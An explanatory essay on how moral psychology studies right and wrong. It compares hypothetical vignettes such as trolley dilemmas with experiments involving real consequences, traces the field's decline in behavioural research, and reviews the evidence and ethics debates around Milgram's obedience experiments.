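# Hypothetical Vignettes, Real Consequences and the Ethics of Studying Moral Behaviour

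## What moral vignettes measure

Moral psychology is the study of how people judge right and wrong, and how they behave when doing right requires a sacrifice or someone may get hurt. Much of its evidence comes from vignettes, which are short written descriptions of imagined situations. Participants respond by making a judgement or saying what they would choose. Experiments in which another person could really be harmed are much rarer, and psychologists disagree about how far answers to vignettes can substitute for their results.

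Suppose an experimenter gives a volunteer £20, and a stranger in a nearby room is about to receive twenty painful electric shocks. Before each shock, the volunteer can spend up to £1 to weaken it, and the full £1 cancels it. The volunteer keeps any money left at the end. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment based on this situation. People who only read about it said they would give up nearly all the money, while people who had real money kept most of it.

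A researcher could record at least four things here:

- A judgement of what is right: "How much should a person in this position pay?" Someone can hold a view on this sincerely without expecting to live up to it.
- A prediction about oneself: "How much do you think you would pay?" This is a forecast, and it can turn out wrong.
- A stated choice: "Imagine you are in this position. How much do you pay?" The participant decides inside the story, and nothing follows from the decision.
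- An act with consequences: the participant has the £20 and either spends it or doesn't. A consequential choice, in general, is one that really changes what happens to someone, such as pain, money or a donation.

Self-predictions and stated choices are hard to tell apart in practice. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) asked students to imagine that a painful shock was about to hit a cage of five mice and that a button would redirect it to a cage holding one. They then asked, "Would you press the button?" One student might answer with a prediction ("knowing me, I'd freeze") and another with a decision. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, treat the answers as predictions. Grouping the two together does little harm as long as nobody treats either as a moral judgement. In his review of the field, *Moral Judgments*,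 Malle (2020) classifies "would you do it?" questions as measures of imagined decisions and notes that they produce different patterns of answers from questions about what is permissible.

Judgement also covers several different measures. Researchers have asked whether an act is bad, wrong, permissible or appropriate, whether the agent should do it, and how much blame the agent deserves. In one experiment that Malle describes, participants considered a theft of clothing worth $1,000 by their own mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how bad they thought the theft was, but not how morally wrong they thought it was. Two vignette studies can therefore disagree because the researchers worded the question differently.

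### The switch and the footbridge

The best-known vignettes are sacrificial dilemmas, which began in philosophy. In these, someone must either let several people come to harm or actively harm fewer to prevent it. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on one and a single man on the other. Foot compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. Both cases trade one life for five, yet most people accept what the driver does and are appalled by the judge. Foot argued that the driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge, however, would be injuring one person to help others, and Foot considered the duty not to injure stricter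 than the duty to help.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander. In what psychologists now call the switch case, a trolley is heading for five workers, and the bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. A bystander who does nothing merely lets five die, so throwing the switch would be impermissible under Foot's explanation. Thomson thought the bystander may still throw it. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a heavy man off a bridge into its path, and everyone Thomson asked said this would be impermissible.

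Greene, Sommerville and colleagues (2001) brought versions of the switch and footbridge dilemmas into psychology in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. In each of two experiments, nine people lay in a brain scanner, read 60 dilemmas and pressed a button for "appropriate" or "inappropriate" after each one. Dilemmas like the footbridge, where the harm is close and personal, were associated with more activity in brain areas that earlier research had linked to emotion. People who called the harmful act appropriate in those dilemmas also took longer to answer. Greene and colleagues concluded that emotion helps explain why most people accept flipping the switch but reject pushing someone. The study recorded judgements and did not test whether anyone would actually push.

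Colman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants decided which children in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal. In the switch version, participants could click a switch to save five children's meals, but one other child would then lose a meal. In the footbridge version, they had to drag a photo of the single child into the path of the threat to save the five meals. Significantly more people judged the action permissible in the switch version, as expected from earlier research, but the proportion who took it did not differ significantly between versions. Colman and colleagues add that a non-significant difference doesn't prove that people acted alike. People's views about what was right were still somewhat related to what they did.

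Psychologists usually call the option with the least total harm "utilitarian" and the refusal to inflict harm "deontological", after the moral theories that would recommend them. Some, including Bostyn and colleagues, use "consequentialist" instead of "utilitarian". These labels don't establish why someone chose an option. Someone who would push the man may want to save more lives, or may just not care much about him. Among the students in the mouse study, approval of utilitarian options rose slightly with enjoyment of effortful thinking, and by almost exactly the same amount with psychopathic traits. Motives for refusing are just as mixed. In *Moral Dilemmas*, Demaree-Cotton and Kahane cite experiments in which participants rejected the sacrifice more often when they believed others were watching. They also cite evidence that some people reach a deontological answer by reasoning about duties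 and rights rather than through gut aversion.

### Average gaps and individual prediction

The complaint that vignettes don't match behaviour can mean two things. It can mean there is an average gap, where people as a group act differently from how they say they would. It can also mean individual prediction fails, where knowing what a particular person said doesn't help predict what that person will do. Critics and defenders of vignettes often confuse the two, but either can be true without the other. Here are ten invented people facing the £20 choice, with two invented versions of how they then behave.

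| Person | Says they would pay | Pays: no average gap, no individual prediction | Pays: large average gap, perfect individual prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £18 | £2 |
| B | £10 | £10 | £2 |
| C | £12 | £14 | £4 |
| D | £12 | £14 | £4 |
| E | £14 | £16 | £6 |
| F | £14 | £12 | £6 |
| G | £16 | £18 | £8 |
| H | £16 | £10 | £8 |
| I | £18 | £16 | £10 |
| J | £18 | £12 | £10 |
| Average | £14 | £14 | £6 |

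In the "no average gap" column, people pay on average what they promised, but the correlation between promises and payments is exactly zero. A and B, who promised £10 each, pay £14 on average, and so do I and J, who promised £18. A researcher who compared only the averages would miss this and conclude that the vignette works perfectly. In the "large average gap" column, everyone pays £8 less than they promised. The averages are far apart, but the ten people stay in the same order, and anyone who knew about the £8 shortfall could predict each payment exactly.

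To estimate what share of a population would do something, researchers need hypothetical and real choices to match on average. To claim that a certain kind of person is readier to inflict harm, they need vignettes to predict individual behaviour. Much vignette research instead compares the same people's responses to two cases to work out what sways them. The psychologists Plunkett and Greene made this point in criticising the mouse study, and Bostyn and Roets replied in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019) that differences within people and differences between people are both worth studying.

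Studies of sacrificial dilemmas have found average gaps between imagined and real choices in both directions. Among students who only imagined the mice, 66% said they would press the button, while 84% of those who stood in front of the cages pressed it. With the orphanage meals, the gap ran the other way. 91% of British and 73% of Chinese participants predicted that they would click the switch, but 80% and 49% did so when the choice was real. So no standard correction would turn imagined answers into real ones, and it is too simple to say that people are more utilitarian in real life.

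Percentages like these can't show whether a person's imagined answer predicts what that person will do, especially when, as with the mice, different people gave the answers and performed the acts. Bostyn and colleagues tested individual prediction separately by having the 192 students who faced the real cages rate ten written dilemmas a week or two before. Their ratings did not significantly predict whether they pressed the button, though they did predict how much doubt and discomfort they reported about it. Among the 83 students who only imagined the mice, ratings of the same dilemmas did predict their answers.

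Dilemma ratings significantly predicted imagined choices but not real ones. That does not show a significant difference in how well they predicted the two. Two other psychologists, Evans and Brandt, tested for that difference directly and did not find one. Bostyn and Roets conceded that the study was too small to settle the comparison, but maintained that it was large enough to detect a modest link between ratings and real behaviour. In addition, only about thirty of the 192 students declined to press, which left little variation in behaviour for any questionnaire to predict.

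A later experiment from Bostyn's group is better evidence because it is much larger and the targets were people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants chose between letting two people receive a real, painful electric shock and shocking a third person instead. Their responses to traditional dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. This suggests that hypothetical answers can help predict individual behaviour, at least for mild physical harm, though many people's actions would still not have been predictable from their answers.

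### What makes a choice real

The word "real" covers several features that an experimenter can supply separately: a victim who actually suffers, a loss to the chooser, the chooser's belief in the situation, and the victim's proximity. Belief can be partial, and the victim can be in the room, on a screen or on another continent. Most studies supply some of these features and leave out others.

A real victim is the feature that experimenters most often leave out. In studies with staged harm, the experimenter leads participants to believe that harm or wrongdoing is real, but it does not occur as described. No mouse received a shock in Bostyn and colleagues' laboratory. In the £20 experiment, the stranger was a confederate, someone who works with the experimenter while posing as another participant, and the "live" video was a recording. Strictly speaking, then, the mouse choice was not consequential,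 and the £20 choice was consequential only for the volunteer's own money.

That need not spoil the results, because a decision depends on what the chooser believes at the time. Bostyn and Roets point out that shocking the mice after the timer ran out would not have made anyone more or less sceptical when choosing. But when the experimenters later asked participants how sure they had been that no shock would come, the average answer was 55%, although only 12 of 198 had been completely sure. Most also said they had felt very uncomfortable, which Colman and colleagues do not accept as convincing evidence that they believed the set-up. Bostyn and Roets answer that the results held when they left out the most sceptical participants. They add that researchers who avoid deception usually don't check for disbelief, even though participants can find a truthful set-up far-fetched too.

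The effect of disbelief also depends on the design. A student who half-doubts that the mice will be shocked discounts the harm to the five and the harm to the one equally, so the balance between them stays roughly the same. But when volunteers choose between keeping real money and sparing a stranger pain, doubting the pain makes them more likely to keep the money. FeldmanHall and colleagues saw this problem and excluded participants who expressed significant doubt.

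In the standard trolley cases, the person at the switch has nothing to gain or lose. But FeldmanHall and colleagues contend that most everyday moral choices set someone else's welfare against one's own gain. If they are right, even a trolley experiment with real victims would leave out personal gain, the motive that most often leads people to hurt each other.

The effect of physical presence is harder to judge. The mice were in front of the students, whereas the Ugandan children were thousands of miles away and their meals would not be affected for weeks. Bostyn and Roets list this distance among the reasons why the two studies might differ. They also note that the children would not have had these extra meals without the experiment, so participants were taking away a benefit rather than inflicting pain. The distance, the type of harm, or the difference between mice and children could explain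 why the average gaps run in opposite directions. At least one study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, tested the effect of presence directly by varying how physically close participants were to the people they might shock. Closeness had no significant effect on what participants did.

Ecological validity is separate from all of these. Here it means how well a finding carries over to the everyday settings it is meant to describe. An experiment can use real mice and still present a choice that hardly anyone faces in everyday life, such as redirecting electric current between cages. FeldmanHall and colleagues think that choices between one life and several are rare outside philosophy. Bostyn and Roets reply that trolley-like choices are more common than they look, since even a white lie does a small active harm for a greater good. On that view, a vignette about whether to lie to a friend could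 have more ecological validity than an experiment with a real shock machine.

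## Why vignettes became the standard method

Social psychologists observe people's actions much less often than they used to. In *Is Psychology Still a Science of Behaviour?*, Doliński (2018) cites an estimate by Baumeister, Vohs and Funder that about 80% of articles in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* studied behaviour in 1976, compared with around 12 to 15% in 2006. In the journal's volume for the second half of 2017, Doliński found that only 18 of 290 studies, about 6%, measured any behaviour beyond answering questions. In 17 of those 18, participants sat and moved their fingers, for instance to solve puzzles or exaggerate their own scores. In the other, researchers observed preschool children at play. An article on moral dilemmas in the same volume reported eight studies, none of which measured behaviour.

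Simon and Wilder (2022) compared every empirical article in the journal from 1982 with every one from 2016 and found the same trend towards more self-report (people's own answers about themselves) and less observation of what people do. These counts cover social and personality psychology in general, but they bear on moral psychology because Malle and Robbins, in *Modern Moral Psychology*, list the journal among the ten general journals that publish the most empirical work on morality. However, Teigen (2018) points out in *The Unbearable Lightness of Finger Movements* that the share of behavioural studies had risen steeply in the ten years before 1976, so the long fall began from a recent high.

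### Control and reach

A written case lets a researcher change one detail and keep everything else the same. In 2009, Greene and colleagues used this to separate two features that the footbridge story combines. One is personal force, meaning that the agent kills with his own physical effort, as in a push. The other is intention, which in their sense means that the plan requires the victim's death, whereas in the switch case the death is a side effect. A researcher can write four versions of a story, with either feature, both or neither, but staging four versions of a real emergency that differ in nothing else would be very hard.

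Written vignettes are also easy to use across countries. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the 2009 experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. Each participant read one trolley dilemma and one with the same structure about a speedboat and people drowning at sea, then rated on a nine-point scale how acceptable the sacrifice was. Bago and colleagues sorted the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western groups, and in all three, people found the sacrifice less acceptable when it required personal force. In the trolley dilemma, ratings fell by 0.85 points in the Eastern group, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western.

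The 2009 experiments had also suggested that personal force matters more when the plan requires the victim's death. Bago and colleagues found strong evidence for this in the Western group. In the Eastern group the evidence was inconclusive, and in the Southern group it depended on the dilemma and on which participants they included. Detecting differences this small takes thousands of participants, and the Eastern and Southern samples for this test fell well short of the 1,800 people per group that the team had planned for.

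The shortfall arose because Bago and colleagues excluded 80.6% of participants from their main analysis, some because they failed attention checks and some because they found the material confusing. The most common reason was that people already knew this kind of dilemma, as 14,502 participants (52.7%) did. The trolley problem is now so well known that it is hard to find participants who are new to it. The personal force result still held in every group when the team put all the excluded people back. But even the full sample consisted mostly of young, educated people with internet access, and it included no small hunter-gatherer societies.

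### Samples, journals and careers

A vignette followed by a rating scale takes a few minutes to complete and works on any computer, which suits Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Teigen found that 55.3% of the studies Doliński had counted used MTurk workers and 22.5% used students. In two issues of the same journal from 2006, students supplied the data for 85 of 88 studies, and only one study recruited online. In *The MTurkification of Social and Personality Psychology*, Anderson, Allen and colleagues (2019) also found a dramatic rise in brief online studies in three leading journals.

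Anderson and colleagues attribute the rise of vignettes to competition. Jobs, promotions and grants go to psychologists who publish a lot, so quick methods spread and slow ones may die out, along with the topics that depend on them. Teigen makes a similar argument and adds that articles now contain more studies. In the 2006 issues he examined, 1 of 22 papers reported more than five studies. About a decade later, 21 of 46 did. Psychologists who need that many studies for one article will find it much easier to write vignettes than to stage emergencies.

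Another explanation starts from the replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings did not recur when other researchers repeated the experiments. Small samples were part of the problem because they give a study low statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Between 2012 and 2015, four social psychology journals, all on Malle and Robbins's list, introduced stricter guidelines on power. Sassenberg and Ditrich (2019) compared 1,300 studies that these journals published before and after the change. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary of their results, *Social Psychology Research Today Has More Participants, Online Studies, Self-Report Measures*, samples grew and online studies became more common. The share of studies that used only self-report rose in three of the journals and stayed the same in the fourth.

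Arslan (2019) reanalysed the data in *How methods and practices changed after the replication crisis in social psychology* and was not convinced that the demand for bigger samples had pushed psychologists towards questionnaires. He noted that the number of studies per article rose over the same years, although he knew of few reformers who had asked for that. Several things were changing at once, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

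Most of the fall in behavioural research had happened by 2006, when MTurk had barely started and the new guidelines were years away. So cheap online samples and demands for statistical power can't have started the decline, though they may well have prolonged it. Pressure to publish is a more plausible cause of the early decline, but none of these counts tests that directly.

Large online samples may also be less reliable than they look. Teigen (2018) thought that most research had found MTurk answers reliable, but Kay (2025) concludes that MTurk data "simply cannot be trusted" and that neither attention checks nor recruiting workers with high reputations solves the problem. In *Too Good to Be True*, a doctoral student estimates that at most 2.6% of the responses in one MTurk sample were valid. If a large share of the answers come from bots or from people who didn't read the story, the results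 are less precise than the sample size suggests.

### Judgement as a subject, and the part ethics plays

Doliński puts more weight on a change in psychologists' interests. During the 1970s they turned to how people process information, form attitudes and judge one another. Research shifted from aggression and altruism, which have to be observed, to stereotypes and beliefs, which researchers can ask about. Teigen doubts this account. He says that behavioural studies were multiplying in the decade after the cognitive revolution began, and that the revolution instead displaced research on caged rats.

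An interest in judgement is a sound reason to use vignettes in moral psychology, whatever its role in the wider decline. Malle and Robbins argue that judging someone else's act and deciding how to act oneself draw on the same norms but involve different mental processes, so findings about one need not apply to the other. For example, a researcher might ask whether people blame a careless driver less than a malicious one when the injury is the same. The researcher is studying a judgement, which people can make about a fictional driver, so the vignette isn't a substitute for observing behaviour.

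Ethics is a separate reason, and psychologists disagree about how much it explains. Teigen thinks stricter review has scared researchers away from anything that might conceivably harm a participant, and delays even acceptable projects. He says only the entertainment industry can now stage experiments like the famous ones on obedience. That is too strong if he means that nobody can study painful choices any more, since Bostyn's group published its experiment with real electric shocks in 2025. Ethics also can't easily explain why researchers stopped observing harmless behaviour, such as whether people share, help or keep a promise, unless the paperwork deterred them.

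In *Moral psychology from the lab to the wild*, O'Connor, Lee and colleagues (2022) call vignettes and similar methods "often highly appropriate" and give two cases: research on things nobody can observe, such as judgements of right and wrong, and research where ethical concerns rule out studying the behaviour in a natural setting, such as a life-or-death dilemma. They attribute the field's general drift away from behaviour to factors other than ethics: calls for greater statistical power, the incentives to publish and compete for resources, and a preference for internal validity (confidence that the experimental change caused the result) over findings that carry over to other settings. They add that the pandemic probably sped up the move online.

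Later papers, including one on AI systems, cite O'Connor and colleagues for a stronger ethical claim than this. O'Connor and colleagues mention ethics in one clause of their introduction. Their experiments are about giving to charity, and no participant harms anyone or decides whether to do so.

### A test with real donations

The point of those experiments was to show that researchers can study consequential choices without giving up control. O'Connor and colleagues asked seven Boston-area charities which items they most needed and put 40 of those items on a website for wedding gift lists. They called this a relief registry. A participant ticks items on the list, and a shop sends them to the charities. The registry can be used in a laboratory or online.

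O'Connor and colleagues used the registry to check their earlier finding that people who imagined themselves helping someone said they were more willing to help. In the earlier studies, the researchers had mostly recorded only what people said. For the new experiments, they wrote a short story to go with each item. The one for an umbrella described an elderly person walking home with armfuls of groceries as it started to rain.

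In the first experiment, each student worked through 30 of the 40 items, spending a minute on each. For ten items, the student read a story about someone in need and imagined using the item to help that person. For another ten, the student read the story but thought about its writing style and where it might have appeared. For the last ten, the student saw only a picture of the item and designed an advertisement for it. The last two tasks controlled for the possibility that simply reading about someone in need, or having seen the item before, would make people give. The students then rated how willing they would be to help the person in each story they had read.

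They learned only after this that they had an extra $20, which they could keep or spend on the registry. Each item cost them $0.50, and the laboratory paid the rest. They could give at most one of each item. Five students gave all 40, so O’Connor and colleagues could not infer their preferences and excluded them, along with one student who had not followed the instructions, which left 30.

The analysis of the second experiment also included 30 students. The extra money was $10, enough for only half the list, so everyone had to choose. The students imagined helping in a place they knew well for ten items, imagined helping in an unfamiliar place for another ten, and thought about writing style for the remaining ten.

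| Experiment | What the student had done with the item | Willingness to help (1 to 7) | Items given, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ($20) | Imagined helping with it | 5.18 | 5.47 |
| First ($20) | Thought about the story's writing style | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| First ($20) | Designed an advertisement for it | Not rated | 3.73 |
| First ($20) | Had not seen it before | Not rated | 4.40 |
| Second ($10) | Imagined helping in a familiar place | 5.08 | 4.13 |
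| Second ($10) | Imagined helping in an unfamiliar place | 4.69 | 3.63 |
| Second ($10) | Thought about the story's writing style | 4.35 | 3.03 |
| Second ($10) | Had not seen it before | Not rated | 2.83 |

In both experiments, students gave significantly more of the items they had imagined using than of the others. Their stated willingness was significantly higher when they imagined a familiar place rather than an unfamiliar one, but the difference in giving was not significant. Since every student did all the tasks, the experiments show that imagining affected which items people gave, but without a comparison group that imagined nothing, they can't show that it made anyone more generous overall.

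O'Connor and colleagues also checked whether students who gave a higher willingness rating to a particular story were more likely to donate the matching item. The link was not significant in either experiment. Each extra point of willingness was associated with about 13% higher odds of donating in the first experiment (p = .086) and 9% in the second (p = .083). With 30 people in each experiment, these results are consistent with either a weak link or no link. The rating also measured something slightly different from the donation, since a student might be very willing to shelter a pensioner caught in the rain but doubt that a charity needs another umbrella.

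So the average effect of imagining carried over from what people said to what they did, but the ratings poorly predicted which items a given person would pay for. O'Connor and colleagues urge caution. They collected the data in 2015 and 2016 without first registering their hypotheses, the samples were small, and they meant the experiments mainly as a demonstration of the method. Students may also spend money they have just been given more freely than their own, and they may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

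### Forecasts or probes

Critics of vignettes usually begin by objecting that they are unrealistic. Bauman and colleagues argued in 2014 that sacrificial dilemmas amuse people, look nothing like the moral problems they meet in life, and trigger different mental processes. Körner and Deutsch (2022), in *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, cite evidence that about a third of participants found the trolley dilemma amusing and about two thirds found the footbridge dilemma so. They also object that in these stories the heavy man will definitely stop the trolley and the five will definitely die otherwise. People learned their moral intuitions in a world where such plans often go wrong, so it isn't obvious what their answers mean when the story rules out failure.

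Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, extend the complaint from the stories to the whole setting. Participants usually read a text alone, in a laboratory or online, with no friends, rivals or bystanders to influence them. Most come from Western countries, and many are students. Vives and Caspar accept that theories built this way offer some insight into how people judge others and what they intend to do, but doubt that the theories predict what people do when the decision is their own. They propose bringing natural surroundings, social interaction and neglected populations into experiments, and they think this would reduce control less than researchers tend to assume.

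Cushman and Greene offered a different defence of dilemmas in 2012. On their account, a dilemma feels hard because separate mental processes push towards opposite answers, so the cases that people struggle with reveal how moral thinking is put together. Dilemmas can serve this purpose even if they don't predict how people will behave. Similarly, opticians can find faults in people's eyesight with a chart of shrinking letters, even though no one reads such charts in daily life.

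An eye chart is useful to opticians because people who do badly on it also have trouble with road signs. Similarly, if dilemmas are to explain moral behaviour as well as moral judgement, a detail that changes people's answers should also change what they do. The evidence is mixed. In the registry experiments, imagining had a similar effect on ratings and on gifts. But in the orphanage experiment by Colman and colleagues, the difference between switch and footbridge was clear in people's judgements and not significant in their choices. Doliński describes an experiment by Tomasz Grzyb in which a thief tried to rob a woman who had stepped out of a train compartment. Passengers were far more likely to react when they were the only witness than when there were three, a well-known result called the bystander effect. But people who only read about the theft gave the same answers however many witnesses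 there were.

A vignette can also measure the wrong thing. In the 2001 brain-scanning study by Greene and colleagues, participants who approved of close, personal harm did so slowly, which seemed to show reasoning overcoming emotion. Vives and Caspar report that a later reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues traced the pattern to a few dilemmas that participants had rejected unusually fast. Averaging the results had hidden these odd dilemmas, a fault unrelated to how realistic the vignettes were.

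Bago and colleagues give another reason to question what dilemmas measure. Their participants also completed a questionnaire measuring two parts of utilitarian thinking. Approval of the sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with accepting harm for the greater good, but only at 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial concern for everyone's welfare. Someone who approves of pushing the man is therefore noticeably more likely than others to accept such harm in general, but only slightly more likely to care about distant strangers.

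*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of dilemma research, describes the evidence that answers to vignettes predict real behaviour as "rather mixed". One reason may be poor measurement, since many studies compared a single answer with a single act, and chance strongly affects both. A weak correlation might become stronger if researchers recorded several of each. Bostyn's group found a moderate link between answers and behaviour involving real shocks, which is a reason not to dismiss vignettes as forecasts, though mild pain is much less serious than the deaths that most of these stories describe.

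### Dilemmas taken from history

Some of these faults are specific to trolley stories, and better vignettes could correct them. Körner and Deutsch wrote 38 dilemmas based on real events. In one, the participant heads the French biomedicine agency in 2007 and must decide whether to introduce a new definition of death for organ donors. The new definition would save many patients who need transplants, but a few donors whom doctors might have revived would die. Other cases deal with conjoined twins, an early smallpox inoculation and the use of torture to find a kidnapped boy.

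The new set also separates the type of moral choice from whether it requires action. In a standard sacrificial dilemma, the utilitarian option is always to act and the deontological option is always to do nothing, so a person who simply dislikes interfering looks like a believer in moral rules. The CNI model, which Vives and Caspar describe, addresses this statistically, using answers to several kinds of dilemma to estimate a person's sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and general preference for inaction. Körner and Deutsch instead reversed the pairing in 12 of their 38 cases. In a case about a ransom for ten hostages, acting would rescue the ten, and the utilitarian choice is to hold back for the sake of a larger number of people.

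In their first study, 545 German-speaking participants, mostly students, rated the historical dilemmas and 15 trolley-type ones on seven-point scales. They rated the historical cases as more typical of real life (5.03 against 3.90), more plausible (4.18 against 3.53) and less absurd (3.15 against 4.73). The footbridge dilemma was rated the most absurd, at 5.90. Participants also spent about 10% longer per word on the historical cases. Körner and Deutsch take this as a sign of engagement, although unfamiliar names and dates might also have slowed participants down. A second study with 244 people in the United States again found the historical cases more realistic and more engaging.

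Realism also seems to matter for the answers. Across all the dilemmas, the more plausible people found a case, the more they approved of the proposed action (correlation 0.49). Yet average approval did not differ significantly between the trolley-type and historical sets. The stories differ in so many other ways that neither result isolates the effect of realism.

Participants in these studies still read a text and ticked a box, and their answers affected nobody. Körner and Deutsch measured how real the dilemmas felt, so it is an open question whether answers to them predict conduct any better than answers about trolleys do. Unlike invented events, real ones have outcomes that participants may already know, and this knowledge may make it hard to judge the choice as it looked to the person who had to make it. Of the participants Körner and Deutsch asked, 22% said they already knew how the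 case of the kidnapped boy had ended, and 19% said the same of the decision to drop the atom bomb.

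## Ethical limits on experiments that harm people

Teigen's complaint about timid ethics review has a long history, much of which concerns the social psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments. Between August 1961 and May 1962, Milgram ran 780 people through sessions at Yale University and nearby in which they could give another person what looked like dangerous electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but participants were often distressed.

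### Milgram's obedience experiments

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) described the first experiment. It paid forty men aged 20 to 50 $4.50 each to take part in what they thought was a study of memory. Each man met a mild-mannered accountant, who was a confederate, and the two drew slips to decide who would teach and who would learn. Both slips read "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner. The experimenter strapped him into a chair in the next room and sat the participant at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts and labelled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". Every participant received one real 45-volt shock to make the machine convincing.

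The participant tested the learner on word pairs and moved one switch higher after each wrong answer. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 and then fell silent, and the experimenter told the participant to treat silence as a wrong answer. When a participant balked, the experimenter used up to four "prods" in order, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." The experimenter ended the session only if the participant still refused after the fourth.

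Milgram had given 14 psychology students a detailed description of the procedure and asked them to predict how 100 Americans would behave. On average, they predicted that 1.2 of the 100 would reach 450 volts. In the laboratory, 26 of the 40 men (65%) did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts. The students were predicting strangers' behaviour rather than their own, but they also worked from a written description. Their predictions were much less accurate than those of the people who imagined the mice or the orphans' meals.

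Many participants sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their skin. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter. Three had what Milgram called uncontrollable seizures, one so violent that he stopped the session.

Most people remember the 65% obedience rate, but Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment, and obedience varied enormously between them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) assembles the results, some of which appear below.

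| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner pounds on the wall but does not cry out | 26 of 40 |
| Learner cries out from the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand on a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the participant to carry on alone | 9 of 40 |
| Two other "teachers", both confederates, refuse | 4 of 40 |
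| A confederate gives the shocks and the participant only reads the words | 37 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
| Learner is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |

Across the 21 versions in which obeying meant giving the maximum shock, 43.6% of participants gave it. The 65% figure is partly a result of how Milgram adjusted the procedure. Russell (2024) reports in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* that Milgram wanted his first official experiment to produce as much obedience as possible and changed the procedure in pilot runs until it did. In the last pilot, participants could neither see nor hear the learner, and almost all of them continued to the maximum shock. Milgram then added the learner's pounding, because he couldn't measure differences in obedience if everyone obeyed. The experiments are therefore good evidence that circumstances strongly affect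 whether people will hurt someone on instruction, but they are a poor guide to what percentage would do so in general.

### How many believed the shocks were real

Participants who saw through the trick suffered less, and their obedience was weaker evidence of willingness to hurt someone. Milgram was confident that few had seen through it. Straight after the first experiment, he asked the forty men to rate how painful the last shocks had been on a 14-point scale. The average was 13.42, so at most one of them could have answered "not at all painful". Russell reports that in a later survey, 80.1% of participants said they had fully or probably believed the shocks were real, though by then they knew the shocks had been fake.

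The psychologist Gina Perry and others have used Milgram's archive to challenge this. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019) describes an analysis of 91 conversations recorded immediately after the sessions. Most of the obedient participants justified carrying on by saying they hadn't thought the learner was really being hurt. However, someone who had believed it and now felt ashamed would also say this.

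A second analysis, *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, is harder to dismiss. Perry and three colleagues used unpublished figures compiled by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, people who fully believed the learner was in pain stopped at lower voltages, on average, than people who had doubts.

In *True believers*, Doris, Niemi and Machery (2024) reject disbelief as a general explanation of the results. In their Scientific American article, *Milgram's Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism*, they write that obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief that the shocks were real. They also ask why people who knew the shocks were fake would have become so upset. The two camps' findings are compatible if belief made people somewhat more willing to stop but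 many believers still continued to the end. In that case, 65% overstates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger, but the true figure is still far above the students' 1.2%.

Russell, drawing on earlier work with Gregory, thinks that whether participants believed the learner was being hurt matters less than either side supposes. A wall hid the learner, so no participant could be certain that he was unharmed, and anyone in doubt could protect him by stopping. One suspicious man stopped, saying he "was not going to take a chance". On this view the experiment is still informative, but it measures willingness to risk hurting someone on a hunch that he is acting, which is a lesser fault than willingness to hurt him.

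Russell also points out that participants' stress was Milgram's best sign that the deception had worked. Calm participants would have suggested that nobody was fooled. Any staged harm has this problem to some degree, because the evidence that it convinces people is often that it upsets them.

### Baumrind's objection and Milgram's reply

The psychologist Diana Baumrind attacked Milgram's obedience study within a year of its publication. In *Some thoughts on ethics of research*, Baumrind (1964) argued that participants have a right to expect the psychologist to care about their welfare, and that research aims seldom conflict with this if the psychologist plans with their interests in mind. According to the Open University's *The case against Milgram*, she quoted Milgram's descriptions of trembling and groaning as evidence of detachment. She accepted that medical researchers sometimes have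 to risk harm to test a treatment, but she didn't think social psychology could offer benefits on that scale. She also saw few parallels between the laboratory and the Nazi death camps, which Milgram had given as a reason for studying obedience, and she feared that the public would come to distrust psychologists.

Milgram replied that he had not expected the tension, and that his critics really objected to what he had found. In a passage quoted in Macmillan's psychology textbook, he asked who would have complained if everyone had stopped at "slight shock". Probably nobody would have, but then no participants would have had convulsions either. His claim of surprise is even weaker, because Russell found that Milgram's research proposal of January 1961, months before the first official session, predicted "extreme tension" in some participants. Whatever he expected at the start, he had seen the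 effects by the end of the first experiment and continued for most of a year.

Milgram's better evidence was a questionnaire he mailed to participants with a report explaining the deception. Medical Xpress (2014) reports 659 replies out of 800. According to Discover's *Seven Things You Didn't Know About Stanley Milgram*, 43% were very glad to have taken part, 40% were glad, and 1.3% were sorry or very sorry. The American Scholar's *New Insight on a Famous Study* adds that 64% said the experiment had not bothered them at all afterwards.

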